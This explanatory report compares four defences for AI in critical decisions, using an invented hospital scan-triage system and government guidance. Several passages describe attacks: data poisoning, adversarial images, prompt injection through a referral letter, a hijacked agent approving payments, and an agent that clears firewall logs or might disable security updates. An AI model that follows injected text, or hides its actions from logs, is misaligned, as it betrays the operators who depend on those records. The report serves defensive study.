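# Risk management, human review, software updates and data recovery as defences for AI systems used in critical decisions

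## What do these four measures protect, and against what?

Hospitals, utilities, armed forces and public agencies use AI systems to support decisions. In an AI-supported decision, a score, flag, ranking or recommendation from the system either guides a person or triggers an action by itself. The decision is critical if an error in it can cause death, serious harm, loss of liberty or loss of an essential service.

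Government cybersecurity agencies repeatedly recommend the same four defences for AI systems used in critical decisions. A risk-management programme is an ongoing process for finding, estimating, treating and rechecking the ways a system can cause loss. Human review means that a person checks an AI output, before or after it takes effect, and can change or stop it. Software updates include patches, which remove vulnerabilities (flaws in software or configuration that an attacker can use). Data recovery is the ability to restore data and systems to a state the organisation trusts. Patching and backups come from ordinary IT security, but AI systems fail in some ways that ordinary software does not.

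Much of this advice comes from five documents. Seven agencies from five countries wrote the US National Security Agency's (NSA's) *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025, and the NSA and its partners published *AI Data Security* that May. Two later guides cover narrower settings. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partners, covers computers that run physical facilities such as dams and waterworks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) covers agents, which are systems, mostly built around a language model, that can use software tools to take actions on their own.

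Five agencies signed all four joint guides, and the UK code builds on earlier guidelines from one of those agencies. The five documents' agreement is therefore closer to one group's settled view than to five separate findings. The documents offer expert advice rather than experimental results, and the agencies report no measured reduction in harm from any of the four measures.

An invented hospital group makes 100,000 chest scans a year, of which 2,000 show something urgent. An AI system flags scans that look urgent and moves them to the front of the radiologists' queue. It flags 90% of the urgent scans, which leaves 200 misses a year (a miss is a real case that the system does not flag). It also flags 5% of the other 98,000, which adds 4,900 false alarms (flags on cases that are not real). So the system flags 6,700 scans a year, and only 1,800 of them, about 27%, are urgent. On an average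 day the radiologists see about 18 flags, of which about five are correct, and roughly every second day an urgent scan waits unflagged in the ordinary queue. These errors are part of the system's normal operation and occur without any attack or broken component.

### From data to action

The decision starts with the data in the old scans and diagnoses from which the model learned, and in the new scans that arrive each day. The accidental failure here is data drift, a change in the incoming data that makes the model less accurate. *AI Data Security* gives the mundane example of a unit changing from miles to kilometres before the data reaches the model. In the hospital group, the cause might be a new scanner at one site.

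The deliberate version is data poisoning, in which an attacker changes the data a model learns from or looks up to make its outputs wrong. Some large image collections are lists of web links, and when a linked domain expires, anyone can buy it and swap the picture behind the link. The NSA and its partners estimate that controlling enough of such a collection to poison it costs roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for one collection. They also describe attackers who edit Wikipedia just before its twice-monthly snapshots, so that nobody has time to correct the page, and cite an estimate that this could poison up to 6.5% of the encyclopedia.

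Those figures are for models trained on scraped web data. If the chest-scan model was trained only on the hospital group's own archive, an attacker would need an insider, a compromised supplier or a way into the archive to poison it. But if the vendor built the scan model on top of a general image model, it inherits whatever the general model learned, including anything learned from poisoned data.

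Drift and attacks are hard to tell apart. The NSA's rule of thumb is that slow change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack. This rule is weak because the agencies' own miles-to-kilometres example of drift would show up overnight, and an attacker can go slowly. The UK government is more pessimistic about detection and warns developers that they will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, "if at all".

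Next, the model turns the scan into a score. Even without an attacker, it makes mistakes, which in the hospital's case amount to 200 misses and 4,900 false alarms a year. Language models can also produce plausible statements that have no basis. An attacker can tamper with the model file or alter the input. An adversarial example is an input carefully constructed to make the model misclassify it, often with changes too slight for a person to notice. In principle, anyone who can alter images before they reach the model could cause it to classify an urgent scan as routine. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners list adversarial examples as a danger in critical security settings, though they report no hospital case.

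Language models are vulnerable to another kind of altered input, called prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. The chest-scan system is not at risk because it takes in only images and doesn't follow instructions. But if the hospital group added a language model that reads referral letters and adjusts the queue, an attacker could add a sentence to a letter instructing the model to put that patient first.

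According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), prompt injection cannot be fixed the way SQL injection was. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers largely solved it by writing queries that keep typed text separate from commands, so that the database cannot execute the text. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing inside it marks one stretch as data and another as instruction. The NCSC concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated. Mitchell (2025), in *NCSC warns AI prompt injection could drive huge UK data breaches*, reported the agency's view that many developers and security professionals were wrongly comparing the two attacks.

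The model runs alongside a good deal of ordinary software, including the image archive, the network, the server's operating system, and the interface that sends scans to the model and returns its flags. This software can fail by accident because of bugs, outages or old equipment that uses a different data format. An attacker can also break in through a vulnerability and read, copy or change what is there. Every added component enlarges the attack surface, which is everything in an organisation's systems that an attacker can reach.

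Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. If an attacker encrypts only the hospital group's AI server, about 270 scans a day, including five or six urgent ones, go back into a plain queue, and the radiologists work as they did before they had the system. If the attacker encrypts the image archive, the radiologists have no scans to read.

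CISA and its partners warn that false alarms burden and distract the operators who receive the output, and can cause further human error. In the hospital, 13 of the 18 daily flags are wrong. They also warn that operators can come to rely on the system, miss what it misses and slowly lose the skill to work without it. Psychologists call part of this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite evidence against it. An attacker can exploit the same trust. In one scenario in the Australian Cyber Security Centre guide, a criminal takes over a tool that a purchasing agent uses and approves payments through the agent's permissions. A person who checks the audit log finds nothing odd, because it shows a trusted agent doing its job.

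The last step is the action, and its consequences vary. For the hospital group they are mild, since a radiologist reads a scan sooner or later than it deserved. CISA and its partners caution that where AI directly controls machinery, a problem can escalate before the operators know of it. Where an agent acts, its permissions determine how much harm it can do. In another of the Australian scenarios, an agent that installs patches can write to every part of the company's devices. When an insider asks it to apply the security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, it does both.

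### What the agencies ask for

Advice on risk management has grown stricter over two years. In 2024 the NSA and its partners asked organisations to make sure an AI system falls within their risk tolerance, to write down the threats and the risks they accept, and to get a threat model (an account of who might attack the system and how) from its developer. The UK government requires developers and operators to analyse threats and manage security risks, and recommends that they update their threat models regularly and cover poisoning and other attacks specific to AI. Unusually, it also admits that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after an organisation has applied its controls. CISA and its partners ask plant operators to consider first whether an established technology would do the job without AI. In 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners said that organisations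 should use AI agents only "for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". That would rule agents out of critical decisions, yet the agencies begin the same guide by observing that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence.

Human review means different things in different documents. The 2024 guide has little about a person checking individual outputs. Its human in the loop is a failsafe for releasing new versions and for automated security tools, so a hospital could follow the guide fully without anyone checking the AI's flags. The UK government's voluntary code comes closer. It recommends that developers make outputs easy for people to assess, and an organisation that follows the code and counts human oversight as a risk control must build and verify technical measures to support that oversight. For industrial plant, CISA and its partners want limits on active control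 by AI without a human in the loop, and they write that language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions. For agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want a person to approve any high-impact action, such as a system reset or the deletion of critical records, and they say the people who design or run the system, not the agent, must decide which actions those are.

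Updates get the least attention of the four measures, and the wording blurs software patches, which repair code, with model updates, which change the trained model itself through retraining, fine-tuning or a new version. The 2024 guide's only instruction under the heading "Update and patch regularly" is to run a full evaluation before putting a new version of the model into service. The NSA and its partners put the advice on software patches elsewhere, among the steps for hardening the environment around the model. The UK government tells developers to supply security updates "where possible", to have contingency plans for cases where they cannot, and to treat a major update as a new model that needs new security tests. *AI Data Security* focuses on refreshing the model with current data. The agentic guide mentions patching mostly in passing, but it warns that an agent told to maximise a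 system's uptime might switch off security updates because they force reboots.

The documents largely agree that organisations should be able to return to a "known good state". The NSA and its partners say this applies after an update causes trouble or an attacker compromises the system. They also recommend keeping logs in an immutable backup, a stored copy that nobody, including administrators, can alter or delete for a set period. The UK government requires organisations to have a recovery plan they have tested. CISA and its partners add that organisations should be able to go back to conventional automation or manual work when the AI performs too badly.

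None of the five documents was written specifically for a system that sorts scans. The 2024 guide is for organisations that run an outside developer's AI system on their own premises or in a private cloud, and it explicitly excludes those that use a system someone else has deployed. If the hospital group sends its scans to a vendor's online service, much of that advice applies to the vendor instead. The American Hospital Association (2025) recommended the operational technology guide to its members, but for physical plant such as energy control, ventilation and life-safety systems.

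### Which measure meets which threat

None of the five documents sets the measures against the threats one by one. The way each threat works settles most of the pairs.

| Threat | Risk-management programme | Human review | Patches | Data recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model errors and drift | Measures them and sets limits | Catches some | No connection | Helps only if an earlier version did better |
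| Data poisoning | Vets sources of data | Catches some wrong outputs, rarely the cause | No connection once the model has learned | Helps if a clean copy exists |
| Altered inputs | Restricts who can touch the inputs | Catches some | No connection | No connection |
| Prompt injection | Limits what the system may do | Can stop an action that needs approval | No cure, though they fix flaws in connected tools | Can undo damage, leaves the weakness |
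| Intrusion through a vulnerability | Finds exposed systems | No connection | Remove the flaw | Restores changed files, cannot recall stolen ones |
| Ransomware | Plans for the outage | No connection | Close one way in | Restores what the attacker encrypted |

The patch column has the most gaps. Poisoning and altered inputs work through what the model has learned, which a patch to the surrounding software does not change. Suppose poisoning lowers the share of urgent scans that a hospital's system flags from 90% to 60%, so that misses rise from 200 a year to 800. Installing every software patch on the day it appears would not reduce that number. The hospital would have to update the model itself, and some remedies for poisoning would come too late. The NSA and its partners note that adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples works only during training.

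Human review protects less against the same attack than one might expect. After the poisoning, flags fall from 6,700 a year to 6,100, or from about 18 a day to about 17. Radiologists who check only the flagged scans see a queue much like the old one, while four times as many urgent scans as before wait outside it. Reviewing the raw data also has limits, since the NSA and its partners warn of subtle edits that look valid to human reviewers but still change what a machine learns. Checking outputs does nothing against intrusion or ransomware, because a radiologist comparing a flag with a scan cannot see who is logged in to the server. Staff who can still read scans in a plain queue are valuable during an outage, but they are then replacing the AI rather than checking its output.

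Data recovery does not protect against altered inputs, because the attack changes nothing in storage. If the hospital restored a perfect copy of the model, the same doctored scan would cause the same error. After a prompt injection, a backup can restore records that an agent deleted, but it won't stop the next malicious letter from working. After poisoning, recovery depends on how old the last clean copy is, and the organisation may not know when the poisoning happened.

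A risk-management programme is relevant to every row, but it stops attacks only through other measures. An organisation can use it to identify gaps in each row and fund measures outside the four, such as tighter control of access to the images or cryptographic checks that show whether someone has altered a file.

The pairs with no direct connection can still be linked indirectly, because real attacks come in sequences. The NSA and its partners point out that advanced attackers often combine methods. An intruder might enter through an unpatched server, reach the archive and change the diagnoses used to train next year's model. Patching the server in time would have kept the intruder out, but patching it a month later would secure the server without correcting the false diagnoses.

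## What does a risk-management programme do?

People use a risk-management programme to decide which other measures to pay for and which risks to accept. The cycle they follow is much the same in every framework, and the hypothetical hospital group with its chest-scan system can illustrate one pass through it.

### The cycle, step by step

The group first lists its AI systems and the decisions each one affects. Finding them all takes more work than one might expect. AI often comes inside other products, such as a model that sharpens images in a scanner's new software. A clinic may also have started pasting referral letters into a chatbot without telling anyone. For each system, the list should show who acts on the output and what happens when it is wrong, since the same model can be fairly harmless in one job and dangerous in another. The chest-scan model only sorts the queue, but if the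 group let it close cases without a radiologist, an error could send a patient home with a collapsed lung.

The length of a list of AI uses depends heavily on what people count. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA disclosed 18 uses of AI for 2024 and 425 for 2025. Its spokeswoman attributed the increase to changes in reporting, not to a major change in use.

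Each system then needs an owner, a named person who is responsible for it and can switch it off. Without one, the IT department in a hospital may assume that the radiologists are counting the findings the system misses, while the radiologists assume that the vendor is.

The owner and the staff write scenarios in which something specific goes wrong and someone is worse off. People can estimate the cost of "an intruder encrypts the image archive and our hospitals cannot open a stored scan for nine days", whereas "cyber attack" is too vague. The scenarios go into a risk register, which lists each one with its owner, an estimate and a planned response. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft guide written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains how such registers can feed into a single risk profile for a whole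 enterprise. NIST, the US agency that develops voluntary technical standards, says in *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) that the approach lets organisations express technical risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other risks. A hospital board could then compare the risk of the scan server failing with the risk of a leaking roof.

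For each scenario, the group estimates how likely it is in a given year and how much it would cost. The group can then make the event less likely, limit the loss, pass part of the cost to an insurer or vendor, or give up the use of AI that creates the problem. The expected loss that remains is the residual risk. Somebody with enough authority has to accept or refuse it, and refusing means buying more protection or leaving the system switched off. This step is a formality if nobody in the group could realistically refuse.

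The group then monitors whether its estimates hold. Misses are easy to track because radiologists eventually read every scan, so the group can count the urgent ones that the system left in the ordinary queue. The same count would reveal a jump in misses after poisoning. The group should restart the cycle after a new scanner, a model update or a new kind of attack, even if it completed the last cycle recently.

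### What the measures are worth

Suppose the group's most expensive scenario is a ransomware attack that causes a long outage of the image archive. Staff estimate a 10% chance of it in any year and a loss of $5 million. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of $500,000 a year. This is an average over many years, with a $5 million loss in about one year in ten and no loss in the others.

Suppose also that patching software promptly halves the chance of an attack and good backups cut the loss to $2 million. These effects are invented, and there is separate evidence on how much such measures achieve in practice.

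| Situation | Chance per year | Average loss per attack | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 10% | $5 million | $500,000 |
| Patching only | 5% | $5 million | $250,000 |
| Recovery only | 10% | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Patching and recovery | 5% | $2 million | $100,000 |
| Patching and recovery, but attackers destroy the backups in half of attacks | 5% | $3.5 million | $175,000 |

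Patching alone saves $250,000 a year and recovery alone saves $300,000. Together they save $400,000, less than the sum of $550,000, because recovery saves nothing on attacks that patching has already prevented. If each vendor quoted the saving from its own product alone, the quoted savings could add up to more than the group's entire expected loss.

An expected loss leaves out some things a board should care about. A 1% chance of losing $50 million also comes to $500,000 a year, but that loss might close the hospitals for good, so the board could sensibly pay more than $500,000 a year to avoid it. A low yearly risk also adds up over time. With both measures in place and a steady 5% chance each year, the group still has about a 40% chance of at least one such attack in ten years.

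Money is a poor measure of deaths, so for critical decisions it makes more sense to count the harms themselves and set a limit on them. The group might decide to switch off the chest-scan system if misses exceed 250 a year, however much time it saves.

### Measures that fail together

The expected loss is $100,000 only if the group can always use its backups after an attack. If attackers destroy the backups in half of attacks, the average loss per attack is $3.5 million, midway between $2 million with backups and $5 million without them. The expected loss then rises by three-quarters, to $175,000.

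This can change what the group should buy. If recovery costs $100,000 a year and the group already patches promptly, adding recovery is worth the money when the backups always survive, because it saves $150,000. When attackers destroy half the backups, it saves only $75,000, so the group loses money. The backup system might work perfectly after a disk failure or a flood, but it fails here because the attack that makes the group need its backups also destroys them.

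Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose two measures each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail at once 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). But if half of each measure's failures come from one shared cause, such as a stolen administrator password, both fail at once slightly more than 5% of the time. The group could estimate each measure's failure rate correctly and still underestimate how often both fail at once by a factor of about five.

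To find shared causes of failure, staff can take the measures two at a time and ask what single event would disable both. The shared cause is often an administrator account that can both install patches and delete backups, so that one password protects two defences. It might also be a supplier that runs both the AI server and the backup service, or the absence of the only engineer who knows how to restore the archive. Human review can fail together with the model it checks if radiologists look hardest at the scans the model flags. Immutable backups remove one shared cause, but a group that has never practised restoring from them may still have another shared cause of failure.

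### Where the likelihoods come from

This arithmetic depends on the 10% at the start. The group can do much better than guess how likely ordinary model errors are, because it can count them, but the likelihoods of attacks on AI systems are mostly guesses.

One reason is that any single organisation has a short record. Suppose an organisation has run five AI systems for four years, or 20 system-years, and knows of no attack on any of them. If the true chance of an attack were 14% per system per year, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no attacks in that time. The organisation's record therefore can't rule out a risk well above 10%.

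The record may also be clean because nobody noticed the attacks. The UK government has warned that developers may never discover poisoned data. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) write in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* that vulnerabilities in AI systems tend to be harder to identify, verify, diagnose and document than those in other computer systems. A hospital can usually tell that ransomware has hit it, because its files won't open and the attackers demand money. But if an attacker doctors a scan so that the model classes it as routine, it looks like any other scan the model got wrong.

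Pooling records from many organisations would help less than it does for fires or car accidents. AI systems differ in what they can access and who can alter their inputs, and a model update can make last year's records irrelevant. Attackers, unlike fires, also seek out poorly defended targets and copy methods that work.

A guess can still be good enough for a decision. Suppose patching and recovery together cost $200,000 a year, and the yearly chance of an attack without them is *p*. The measures reduce the expected yearly loss from *p* × $5 million to (*p* ÷ 2) × $2 million, a saving of *p* × $4 million. This is more than they cost if *p* is above 5%. The staff don't have to agree on whether the chance is 8% or 20%, because the measures are worth the money in both cases.

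If the group's guesses range from 2% to 30%, the measures would save between $80,000 and $1.2 million a year for the same $200,000. Its members still disagree, but they know what they disagree about, and they can see that wrongly skipping the measures could cost far more than wrongly buying them. This comparison assumes that the backups survive.

### The dispute over red, amber and green

Many organisations skip these figures and use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity with each cell coloured red, amber or green. The best-known criticism of the practice, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), argues mathematically that a matrix can put very different risks in the same cell and can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. It also shows that a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when severe events are rare and mild ones are frequent.

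The hospital group's figures show how this happens. Suppose "medium" likelihood runs from 10% to 50% a year and "medium" loss from $1 million to $10 million. Scenarios with medium likelihood and medium loss are amber, and those with low likelihood and medium loss are green. An 11% chance of losing $1.1 million is amber, with an expected loss of $121,000. A 9% chance of losing $9 million is green, although its expected loss is $810,000. The amber cell alone covers expected losses from $100,000 to $5 million.

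The same grid also hides the effect of the group's spending. The ransomware scenario starts amber, and patching turns it green. Adding recovery cuts the expected loss from $250,000 to $100,000, but the rating stays green. It also stays green after the discovery that attackers can destroy half the backups, so a board that saw only the colours would not learn that two of its defences can fail together.

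Defenders of the matrix reply that precise figures are no less misleading when data are scarce. If nobody knows whether the chance of a $5 million loss is 2% or 30%, an expected loss calculated from either figure looks far more certain than it is. A coloured grid at least gives a radiologist, a lawyer and an engineer the same list to discuss, and it can separate frequent, ruinous events from rare, trivial ones. Cox himself recommended using the matrix cautiously, not abandoning it, and wanted users to explain the judgments built into it.

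This reply is a fair reason to use colours for a first sort of 50 scenarios, but a weaker reason to stop there. Thin data make a colour as uncertain as a number, and a range such as 2% to 30% shows that uncertainty in a way a single colour can't. For the few scenarios that will decide where the money goes, the group should write down a range and work out the break-even point.

### How NIST organises the work

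NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. It is voluntary and groups the steps of the cycle under four headings:

- **Govern** covers policies, the inventory and who answers for what.
- **Map** means setting out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong, in enough detail for a first decision on whether to go ahead.
- **Measure** covers testing and tracking. NIST asks organisations to document the risks they cannot measure as well as those they can, which suits attacks on AI.
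- **Manage** means ranking the risks, treating them, recording what remains and being able to switch the system off.

NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk is too much. Megas and colleagues noted in December 2025 that NIST was revising its risk-management framework. AlgeriaTech News reports that in April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a version aimed at critical infrastructure, including energy, healthcare and transport.

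The Cyber AI Profile by Megas and colleagues is narrower. It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, with its 106 desired outcomes, to AI in three "focus areas". Secure covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, Defend covers using AI in cyber defence, and Thwart covers resisting attackers who use AI. In the draft, Megas and colleagues give each outcome a proposed priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational) in each area. They call this ranking "a subjective exercise" that rests on observation and expert judgment, so some of Cox's warnings apply to it too.

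Three of the outcomes show what the draft asks for in practice. Under GV.OC-05, which has priority 1 for Secure, organisations should identify which business outcomes rely on AI and tell the teams concerned. In the hospital group, this would mean telling the emergency department that the reading order depends on the AI server. GV.OC-04, also priority 1 for Secure, covers the services that outsiders depend on. Users should know when the system makes mistakes and what to do then, and the organisation needs guardrails and backup plans. Under GV.RM-02, organisations should include AI-specific risks in their formal statements of risk tolerance and revisit them often. This outcome has priority 2 for Secure and Defend and priority 1 for Thwart, because new kinds of attack may call for new limits.

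For many other outcomes, the only entry is that standard cybersecurity practices apply. The draft covers only cybersecurity, so a hospital could achieve all 106 outcomes and still miss 200 urgent scans a year. It would need the broader framework or its own programme to detect this problem.

The profile is unfinished. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 and held further working sessions in April and May. The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". D2P Magazine reported that NIST planned to release the next draft, the first full public one, in 2026.

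The "SI" stands for "super intelligence" and is unrelated to the content. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", without changing which technologies the law covers (Mondaq, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*). The timing was awkward for NIST, because a consistent AI vocabulary and the stability of the profile were among the main themes of a January workshop on the draft (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*).

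### What the law requires

NIST's frameworks are guidance that a private hospital doesn't have to follow. In the European Union, Article 9 of the AI Act will require a risk-management system from providers of high-risk AI, meaning the companies that develop it or sell it under their own name. Providers will have to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse. They must then adopt measures that reduce the risks to a level they judge acceptable. They must also test the AI against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, and continue the whole process throughout the AI's life.

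Assessing only the cost of an outage to the hospital group would not satisfy Article 9, which is about harm to people. The Article 9 duty falls on the vendor of the chest-scan system, while the hospital group has other duties as the user. Article 14 covers human oversight separately.

These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists by field, such as law enforcement and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act as first passed put medical devices in the second group.

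US federal agencies must follow a binding rule from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, defines AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used for patient diagnosis, decisions on bail and parole, or the safety-critical functions of infrastructure.

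Agencies must test such a system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the system and train the people who operate it. They must also provide human oversight, a way to appeal where appropriate, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. The impact assessment is the requirement most like the cycle described above. A reviewer who had no part in developing the system must comment on it, and then a named person must sign to accept the risk.

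Small pilots are exempt from these duties if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The memo does not cover national security systems, which fall under separate policy, so it excludes much of the armed forces' use of AI.

OMB also leaves some risks out of its definition, including those to the security and privacy of the data agencies use to train AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in a March report that OMB's guidance did not fully address privacy risks, according to MeriTalk's *OMB AI Guidance Needs Stronger Privacy Focus, GAO Says*.

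In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* still directed agencies to the memo's requirements. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring a system into compliance or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and pulled back or retired four others. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that an independent review had not been completed and that monitoring protocols were still in development. Five departments had published no update, including Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, and Commerce, which includes NIST.

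The Department of Energy instead reclassified two deployed uses as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Reclassifying a use may be correct, but it ends the duty to manage the risk without reducing the risk. FedScoop found that agencies classed as high-impact 12% of the roughly 3,600 AI uses the government disclosed for 2025. Agencies listed another 110 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, often arguing that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

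Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this test was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, said it would be much easier to determine whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test seems better for AI-supported decisions, where a person nearly always acts on the AI's output before it affects the outcome.

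The definition of high-impact AI, the category with stricter rules, was still unsettled in August 2026. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports the government personnel office's advice that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside this category. Yet OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening.

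Veterans Affairs includes AI that assists in reviewing the results of colonoscopies and breast exams on its high-impact list. A federal hospital could make a similar argument against listing a chest-scan system, because the radiologist's reading is the basis of the diagnosis and the flag only changes the order of the queue, but Veterans Affairs has not argued this for its comparable tools.

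## Do organisations with these security measures suffer fewer incidents?

The hospital group's budget assumed that prompt patching halves the chance of a ransomware attack, but that figure was invented. To estimate the real effect, researchers compare the number of incidents in organisations with and without a security measure. Organisations with the measures mostly suffer fewer incidents, but it is much less clear how much of the difference the measures cause. The incidents counted are also ordinary break-ins, not failures of AI systems.

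*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) is the broadest review of this evidence. Three years earlier, Woods and a different co-author had reviewed the academic studies and concluded that nobody could yet tell which measures reduce harm. The newer review ranks the measures, which was possible mainly because insurers had begun to publish what they learn from claims.

### How the review ranks the measures

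Woods and Seymour accepted a study only if it used data from real systems exposed to real attackers, tested a security measure, procedure or technology, and tracked an outcome that matters to the whole organisation. The last condition excludes, for example, a test of whether an antivirus program recognises a particular virus. Eighteen studies qualified, 11 from industry and seven from academics. They extracted 128 variables from these studies, each with a figure for how strongly it was associated with better or worse outcomes.

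Woods and Seymour couldn't average the studies' results into one estimate, as medical reviewers often do with trials, because the studies measured different things in different ways. Some counted insurance claims, others counted infected devices, and IBM estimated the cost of data breaches. One study measured "reducing the attack surface" with a broad question about secure settings, while another counted open network ports. So they grouped similar variables and looked for security measures that repeatedly ranked near the top across studies. This ranking doesn't show how much each measure reduces risk. The hospital group can use it to help decide what to buy first, but not to work out whether patching cuts its 10% chance of an attack to 5% or to 9%.

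Attack surface came first and the speed of patching second. The first result partly reflects an organisation's size. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and dozens of security indicators together explained only another 3%. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re likewise found that revenue was the best predictor of a claim. A hospital group can't shrink to become a smaller target, but it can reduce the rest of its attack surface by closing unused ports, removing unneeded software and enforcing secure settings, which security staff call hardening.

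The evidence for patching is more consistent. In two studies by the insurance broker Marsh and companies that scan networks from outside, patching speed was the second-best predictor of claims. In one of them, the best predictor was the scanning company's overall score, which includes patching speed. The insurer Coalition (2023) found that customers with even one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim. According to Woods and Seymour, Coalition's customers with software that its maker no longer supports or patches were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim as those without it, the largest effect in Coalition's data.

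At-Bay, another insurer, reported claims from 0.19% of firms that ran Microsoft's email server themselves and 0.07% of firms that used Google's online email. The first group was nearly three times as likely to claim, but the difference was only 12 claims per 10,000 firms.

### What a score of 5.58 means

The most quoted figures come from Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023). Marsh matched its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims and reported incidents over a year starting in November 2020. For each question, it divided the share of "no" firms that had an incident by the share of "yes" firms that had one. A score of 2 means that firms without the measure were twice as likely to have an incident.

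| Measure | Score | Firms that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings (hardening) | 5.58 | 96% |
| Control of administrator rights on staff computers (privileged-access management) | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on each device | 2.23 | 82% |
| Monitoring centre with automatic alerts | 2.19 | 88% |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 24% |
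| Test phishing emails to staff at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Target of patching critical flaws within 7 days | 1.57 | 53% |
| Checking email attachments in isolation before delivery | 1.56 | 75% |

The score for hardening depends on the 4% of firms that lacked it. If there were 1,000 firms and 2% of the 960 with hardening had an incident, that would be about 19 incidents. A score of 5.58 would then mean four or five incidents among the 40 firms without hardening. Two fewer incidents among those 40 would lower the score to about 3. Firms that lack a measure 96% of their peers have are probably unusual in other ways too.

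In the patching rows, a target of fixing critical flaws within a week went with a smaller benefit than the same target for high-severity flaws, even though critical flaws are worse. This may be because many firms hurry to fix critical flaws, while only well-run firms aim to fix high-severity ones just as fast, so the larger benefit partly reflects how well-run they are. Firms were also asked about their targets, which they can miss.

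Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, scored only 1.44, and only when firms used it for remote access, administrator accounts and critical data together. The separate questions about administrator accounts and critical data scored 0.85 and 0.84, which means firms that answered yes had slightly more incidents. But the review also cites a Microsoft study in which the same measure cut the risk of a hacked account by 99%. Both results can be right, because an attacker who can't get past the second check on one account can look for another account without it, or for an unpatched server. Woods and Seymour suggest that firms introduce the measure unevenly, and that Marsh's clients may face more capable attackers.

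The hospital group also can't multiply the scores to estimate the combined effect of several measures. Multiplying the scores for hardening and control of administrator rights would give a factor of 16, but Marsh McLennan tested each measure separately and warns that firms tend to have several of them at once.

### Backups, plans and boards

There is much less evidence on recovery. Marsh left backups out of its 2023 scores because it wanted measures that affect how often incidents happen, and backups mostly affect how bad they are. The review's main evidence comes from Arete and Cyentia, two security companies that studied ransomware cases. Victims with backups were about as likely to pay the ransom as victims without them. However, 65% of victims who could recover paid, compared with 84% of those who couldn't, and they paid a smaller share of the original demand (38% compared with 54%).

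Woods and Seymour call the second result "somewhat tautological", since a victim who can restore its files has less reason to pay. Taken with the first result, though, it suggests that many victims had backups that did not get them running again. A hospital board therefore learns too little by asking only whether backups exist. Payment is also a poor measure of harm, because a hospital that refuses to pay may still be without its image archive for weeks.

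The closest evidence in the review on risk-management programmes is IBM's 2023 study of the cost of data breaches. It examined how 26 factors related to the cost of a breach. Building security into software development was associated with the largest saving, followed by staff training and then by having and testing an incident response plan. Having a response team ranked fifth, board oversight 16th and appointing a chief information security officer 18th. All the organisations in the study had already had a breach, so it can't show whether governance prevents breaches, but it suggests that practising the response to a breach saves more money than board oversight or appointing a chief information security officer.

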